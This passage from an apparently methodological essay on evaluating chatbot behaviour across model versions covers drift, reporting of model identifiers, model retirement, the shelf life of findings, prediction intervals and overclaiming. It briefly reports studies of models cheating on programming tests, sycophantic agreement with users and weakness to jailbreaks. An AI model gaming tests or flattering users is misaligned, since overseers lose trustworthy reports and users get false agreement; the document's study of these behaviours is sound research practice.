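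Results may be mixed, for example if only the new version responds to the article. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the team can still check whether the new one agrees without the article. If it does, the article wasn't needed. If nobody knows which version produced each answer, the team can report only that the answers differed. This problem can arise even within a single chat, since ChatGPT has continued old conversations with newer models.

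The assistant may change its answer without considering the evidence. To check this, the team could also try an article that has nothing to do with the Great Wall. If the assistant changes its answer just as often, it was probably giving in to pressure rather than changing its mind.

### A scale of claims

The evidence a team needs depends on how much it wants to claim. On this scale, each claim requires the evidence for the ones above it as well:

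| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It produced this text once | A dated record of the full conversation and the product used |
| It usually gives this reply to this prompt | Many repeats on one version, in fresh conversations |
| It shows this pattern on prompts of this kind | Many prompts from a defined source, in several wordings, with a margin of error that allows for similar replies to the same prompt |
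| This version has this disposition under stated conditions | Varied roles, stakes and settings, tests on which rival explanations disagree, and successful predictions of new cases |
| It has this disposition across versions | The same tests on several identified versions, with results within a margin set in advance |

The detection method can limit a claim at any level. AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly warns that its counts of cheating aren't "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

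Gray Swan's scores support claims about a pattern in each model. Vaid's experiments support a stronger claim about GPT-5.6 Luna because Vaid varied the conditions, tested explanations against each other and recorded predictions in advance, although every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The team in the running example can claim a pattern for each half of its study if it used enough different statements. To claim that the week 7 version tends to side with its users, the team would also need results from the neutral questions and from users who enjoy being proved wrong, and it would need to have correctly predicted a set of new cases. To claim the same of the company's assistants in general, it would have to repeat all of this for several more versions.

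## Reporting the study and saying how far its findings reach

The team in the running example stops collecting data on 29 March. If the team takes three months to write the paper and the journal takes another nine to publish it, readers will see the results about a year later. By then they probably won't be able to use either version of the assistant, so they will have to judge the study from what the team recorded and kept.

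### What the report should contain

For the simplest form of the study, in which agreement with false statements rose from 20% to 30%, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | "Fast" in the app's menu; the app shows no dated version |
| Dates and times | 1,200 replies from 5 January to 29 March 2026, each with its time in UTC |
| Interface | Free web app, used from the UK with 12 new accounts |
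| Settings | Web search off; training on the team's conversations off; no control over temperature |
| Instructions | None from the team; the provider does not publish its own |
| Memory | Off, with a new conversation for every statement |
| Update log | Provider's notice of 16 February; no other notices in weekly checks |
| Reference prompts | 290 replies a week; first alarm on 17 February |
| Deviations from the plan | Two days missing in week 3; new scorer in week 9, then used to rescore every reply |
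| Stored outputs | Full text and scores of all replies, in a public archive |

"Unknown" is a good entry because it shows that the team looked. Even a rough version and a date are worth reporting because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, they at least help readers see when the same behaviour should definitely not be assumed. For an open-weight model, Michaelov and colleagues also ask for the source and date of the download, the hardware and software, and the code.

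The model identifier needs more care than it usually gets, because the model that answers may not be the one the researcher requested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found that Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026. Google lists the redirect in its changelog but not in the replies. A team that uses an API should save the name it requested, any name or code the API returned, and a dated copy of the provider's notices.

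Facchini's own study shows why a missing record can matter. The audit had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini sent the same prompts to the dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 September 2025 and again exactly a year later, with 5,400 calls each time. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects suggests that the pattern changed (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test.

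If a pinned snapshot drifted this much, it matters to everyone who relies on pinning. According to OpenAI's documentation, infrastructure changes a few times a year can alter the output of an unchanged model. But the saved replies from 2025 don't include a record of which model produced them, and no bill for GPT-4.1 survives from that time. The evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the code that Facchini ran. Saving one more field with each reply would have removed much of the doubt.

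The setting that allows training on conversations is easy to forget. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 212 papers from the first year of ChatGPT and found that 90 of them (42%) had used the web interface, where OpenAI could train on what users typed. They found no sign that any of the researchers had opted out. They estimate that these papers exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets. If the team sends the same false statements every week with this setting on, a later version may have been trained on them, and a fall in its agreement with those statements might not extend to others. Holding back some false statements until after the update would help the team check this.

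Reference-prompt results need a margin of error, especially when they show no change. For the small project reported in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) put 78 fixed questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day through a pinned version of Claude Code. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower in days 21 to 30 than in the first ten days, with a standard error of 1.8, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. NinjaHawk fairly describes this as no detectable degradation, but readers also need to know that the project could have missed a fall of several points. The logs and deviations are public, so anyone can redo the calculation.

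*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds two items for trials with people: an account of how the researchers monitored whether participants followed the rules on AI use, and a statement of scope. The statement of scope should name the people, task, setting and AI system the findings are meant to apply to, and the further evidence needed to extend them. It probably does more than any other item to stop a team from overclaiming, though it is uncomfortable to write.

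### How often papers leave it out

Many published papers lack even the first item. *Chasing Shadows*, presented by Evertz, Risse and colleagues in February 2026, examined all 72 papers on language models and security that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then resolved their disagreements. In 53 papers (74%), they could not tell exactly which model the researchers had used, and in another nine they could not tell for part of the work. None of these papers mentioned the problem. The reviewers also judged that 34 of the 72 papers (47%) probably generalised, at least in part, to other models without enough evidence.

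To see whether the omission matters, Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hateful tweets whose original report named the model only as GPT-4:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of hateful tweets it caught |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 89% | 82% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77% | 41% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82% | 62% |

Few readers would take "GPT-4" to include GPT-4.1, which OpenAI sells under a separate name. But the largest gap is between the first two rows. Someone who built a filter relying on the original paper could have caught either four-fifths or two-fifths of the hateful tweets.

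These papers come from two neighbouring fields and are two to three years old, so reporting may have improved since. Reporting requirements seem to help. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, a review of over 2,000 works from 2020 to 2024, found that conference checklists reduce some reporting problems but are not enough on their own. A journal could refuse to send a paper to reviewers until its authors state the model version and dates or say that they don't know them.

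### When a version is retired

Once a provider retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. By October 2026, their providers had shut down two, a hosting company had withdrawn a third, DeepSeek-V3.1, from its standard service, and OpenAI had announced an end date for the fourth. DeepSeek-V3.1 is open-weight, so a researcher with enough hardware can still run it.

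Facchini also compared the notice that providers promise with what they gave. These were the policies on 29 October 2026:

| Company | Promised notice for standard models | A model from the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 snapshot: 3 months |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Together AI (host) | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date on record |
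| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model, and the companies can edit the pages that contain these promises. Even a provider that gives 60 days' notice could announce a model's retirement after a 12-week (84-day) study starts and retire the model before the study ends. The mismatch is worse for rules that rely on old results, such as New York City's, which accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, longer than any notice period in the table.

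If a team stores the full text of the replies, another researcher can still check the code for mistakes after the model changes, apply a better scorer, measure something the team ignored (such as how often the assistant hedged), or reweight the statements to match what users really ask. The code is well worth checking, since *Principles and Guidelines* cites an estimate that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. But stored replies don't show how the old version would have answered questions the team never asked it, so it is sensible to run a few extra conditions while that version is available, even if nobody plans to analyse them yet.

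Donated conversations may contain names or health details, so the team usually can't publish them. It can deposit them with an archive that vets each request for access, and publish the replies to statements the team wrote itself.

Some providers keep the weights of retired models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of every model it has released or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It lists the loss of research on past models among the downsides of retirement. It also promises a report on each retired model, including a staff interview with the model about its development and use. These commitments don't give researchers a right to run the models, and the interviews are no substitute because outsiders can't choose the questions.

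Companies can do more, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it in the Claude app for paying users and on the API for people who apply, and said it would grant access liberally. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number. That cost explains why a company won't keep every model on sale, but it is a weaker reason against running an old model for a few days a year for experiments that researchers have booked in advance. Even then, researchers would get the old weights, but perhaps not the instructions, filters and memory that the app used with them.

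### How long findings last

Even if nobody can repeat a study on the old model, researchers can repeat it on new ones to see whether the result still holds. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings on subjects from sycophancy to cultural bias. For each finding, they ran the same test on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026, including large and small models, both open and closed.

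For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to effect size against model release date and read off its value at 30 September 2026. They divided this value by the effect in the original paper to get the relative effect size, where 1 means the effect is as strong as it was and 0 means it has gone. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
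|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; missing facts in the middle of long texts; giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Some social biases; preference for longer answers when judging; weakness to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring its own text when judging; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven "random" numbers |

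Most of the findings had expired or clearly weakened within 15 months of publication. Those that expired were mostly about failures of ability, which developers have good reason to fix. In 2023, for instance, William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other recent models still did.

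The results on sycophancy are the most interesting ones for the team in the running example. Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception expired, including the finding that models tend to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but the tendency to praise whatever the user seems to like grew stronger. A paper that described either tendency only as "sycophancy" would have misled later readers about the other.

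The 44% figure comes from widely cited findings, which aren't a random sample. They tend to be striking, and striking results are more likely to be overestimates, which shrink when the study is repeated whether or not the models have changed. Developers also read famous papers and may train their models to remove the behavior reported in them, and the test questions may have entered the training data. These effects would make widely cited findings fade faster than obscure ones. Researchers may also prefer to cite more solid work, which would have the opposite effect, but I expect that effect to be smaller.

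Even for a random sample of 50 findings, the 95% interval around 44% would run from about 31% to 58%. The threshold is also relative, so if the share of fake references fell from 55% to 11%, the finding would count as expired even though about one reference in nine would still be fake. An expired finding can still correctly describe the original model.

The direction of an effect may last longer than its size. In Facchini's audit, founders from elite universities had the advantage in all 16 runs, across five developers and 13 months, but the size and form of that advantage varied. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders at a rate 7 percentage points higher than others and gave the ones it funded about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap in the funding rate was 33 points but the gap in the amount was only about €9,000, so someone who checked only the amounts would have concluded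 that the bias had mostly gone.

Researchers also move on from models faster than they used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models across 108,514 papers that cited them, using a classifier to separate papers whose methods involved a model from those that only mentioned it. The study defines a model's lifespan as how long its yearly use stays above half its peak. For each year later that a model was released, its time to peak use was 27% shorter and its lifespan was 23% shorter. At that rate, a model released three years after another has less than half its lifespan (0.77<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.46). Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of those released in 2023 peaked after about 18 months.

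The estimates come from yearly counts for 57 models whose use had visibly peaked. Leaving out models whose use was still rising could exaggerate the trend, but only five models were excluded for lack of a peak, and the result held when Trišović required longer periods of observation. Open-weight models went out of use about as fast as closed ones.

Commercial users switch models even faster. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a web hosting company, that put the half-life of a model's use at six weeks. If that rate holds, a model will have a quarter of its original traffic by the end of a 12-week study. Vercel's customers are software developers, who can switch models by changing a line of code, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly schools or hospitals switch.

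### Predicting the next version

A school that reads the team's paper will want to know whether the advice to ask for criticism will work on the version its pupils use. Suppose the team has tested the advice on four versions, and it lowered agreement by 10, 8, 3 and 5 percentage points. The average is 6.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 11.4. That interval is for the average effect over many versions of this kind. The school needs a prediction interval, which is for the effect in one new version:

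$$\bar{x} \pm t_{k-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

Here *x̄* is the average effect, *k* is the number of versions, and *s* is the standard deviation of their effects, which is 3.11 points. With four versions, the value of *t* is 3.18, and the interval is

$$6.5 \pm 3.18 \times 3.11 \times 1.118 \approx 6.5 \pm 11.1$$

or from about −4.6 to 17.6. The advice might therefore work very well on the next version, do nothing, or even make agreement a little more common.

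Thousands of extra users would barely narrow this interval, because they would make the estimate for each version more precise without reducing the differences between versions. If each of the four effects has a standard error of 1 point, removing that error completely would narrow the interval only from ±11.1 to about ±10.5. Studying more versions would narrow it further. With 10 versions and the same average and spread, the interval would run from −0.9 to 13.9. With an unlimited number, it would still run from 0.4 to 12.6 because the versions themselves vary that much.

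The calculation assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution, that each version's effect is an independent draw from it, and that the next version's effect will come from the same distribution. Four effects are too few to test these assumptions, and the last two are doubtful for a product whose versions build on each other. If the effects above are in order of release, they fall by about 2 points per version. A straight line fitted to them predicts an effect of 1.5 points for the fifth version, with an interval from about −13 to 16. The effect for a completely new kind of model could fall outside either interval.

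Real data show the same contrast between a precise average and an uncertain prediction for the next case. In October 2026, Facchini ran six models on six startup pitches, with 5,400 calls for each of the 36 combinations, or almost 200,000 in total. The average advantage for elite founders was 0.49 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.56. But 98% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences rather than sampling error. Facchini's figure for those differences gives a rough prediction interval of about 0.05 to 0.93 for another such combination. The interval should be wider still for a new model, because the study included only six models.

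### The complaint about outdated models

Critics now routinely object that a study of AI tested old models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives the example of an Oxford University study in which people used chatbots to decide what to do about medical symptoms and often got wrong advice. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose pointed out that the study had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time Axios wrote about it, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2.

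The objection is sound against a claim about today's products, and Queen and Zou's results strengthen it. But its force depends on what caused the poor results. The Oxford researchers found that the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full description of a case, while people using the same models did so in about a third of cases or fewer. Much of the trouble came from what people left out and how they read the replies. A model with more medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix that, though one that asked better questions might.

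Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, defends the same study on different grounds. Reiter argues that it matters little which of several obsolete models scored best, but that if they all fail in the same way, the cause may be a basic limit of the technology. This is a good reason to look at several models, although three models from one period are weak evidence of such a limit. Models from 2023 shared many failures, such as miscounting letters, that have since become less common.

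Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that another reason to keep publishing is that the only checks on AI systems would otherwise be those inside the companies. Old results also remain useful as history. For example, a regulator who asks what a chatbot told people in 2024 needs evidence about the 2024 version.

Researchers can avoid some of the delay. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, advises them to post papers online before peer review, as Queen and Zou did, or perhaps to skip review for results that will soon be out of date. Posting first seems clearly right. Skipping review is riskier because coding errors are common, and it doesn't shorten the months of data collection. A team can do more for later readers by publishing its statements, scoring rules and code, so that someone else can run the test on a new version in an afternoon. A study of how pupils learn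 over a school year can't be repeated that quickly, even with the same materials.

### Sentences that claim too much

Turner's example of an outdated study is an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One*, which states that doctoral students "consistently outperform" generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer exam questions. But every AI answer in the study came from ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Turner notes that the researchers acknowledge this limitation in their discussion, which doesn't help someone who reads only the sentence making the claim. That sentence could have named the model in a few extra words.

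The corrections below use the figures from this section and the running example:

| Claims too much | Better |
|---|---|
| Doctoral students outperform generative AI. | Doctoral students outperformed ChatGPT with GPT-4o on these biology questions. |
| AI chatbots accept a quarter of false statements. | The free app accepted 20% of our 600 false statements before 16 February 2026 and 30% of 600 from that date to 29 March. |
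| The update made the assistant more sycophantic. | Agreement with the same false statements rose by 10 points when the provider updated the app. We don't know which part changed, or whether the assistant became more agreeable or worse at spotting errors. |
| The assistant did not change in weeks 1 to 6. | Weekly tests found no change in weeks 1 to 6. A comparison of two weeks would have caught a rise from 20% to 30% about 80% of the time, and could easily have missed a smaller one. |
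| Asking for criticism lowers agreement by 6.5 points. | Asking for criticism lowered agreement by 3 to 10 points in the four versions we tested. In the next version, the effect could plausibly be zero. |
| The new version values pleasing users over the truth. | The new version agreed with false statements more often when users sounded sure of them. |

The team can make the last correction only if it has sent the same statements in both a confident and a neutral tone, which the simplest form of the study doesn't do. If it hasn't, it should leave the sentence out.

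Most of the corrections also change the verb to the past tense. "Accepted" describes replies the team has on file, while "accepts" is a prediction about a product the provider may have changed since then. To make that prediction, the team should give an interval and say which versions the prediction is based on.
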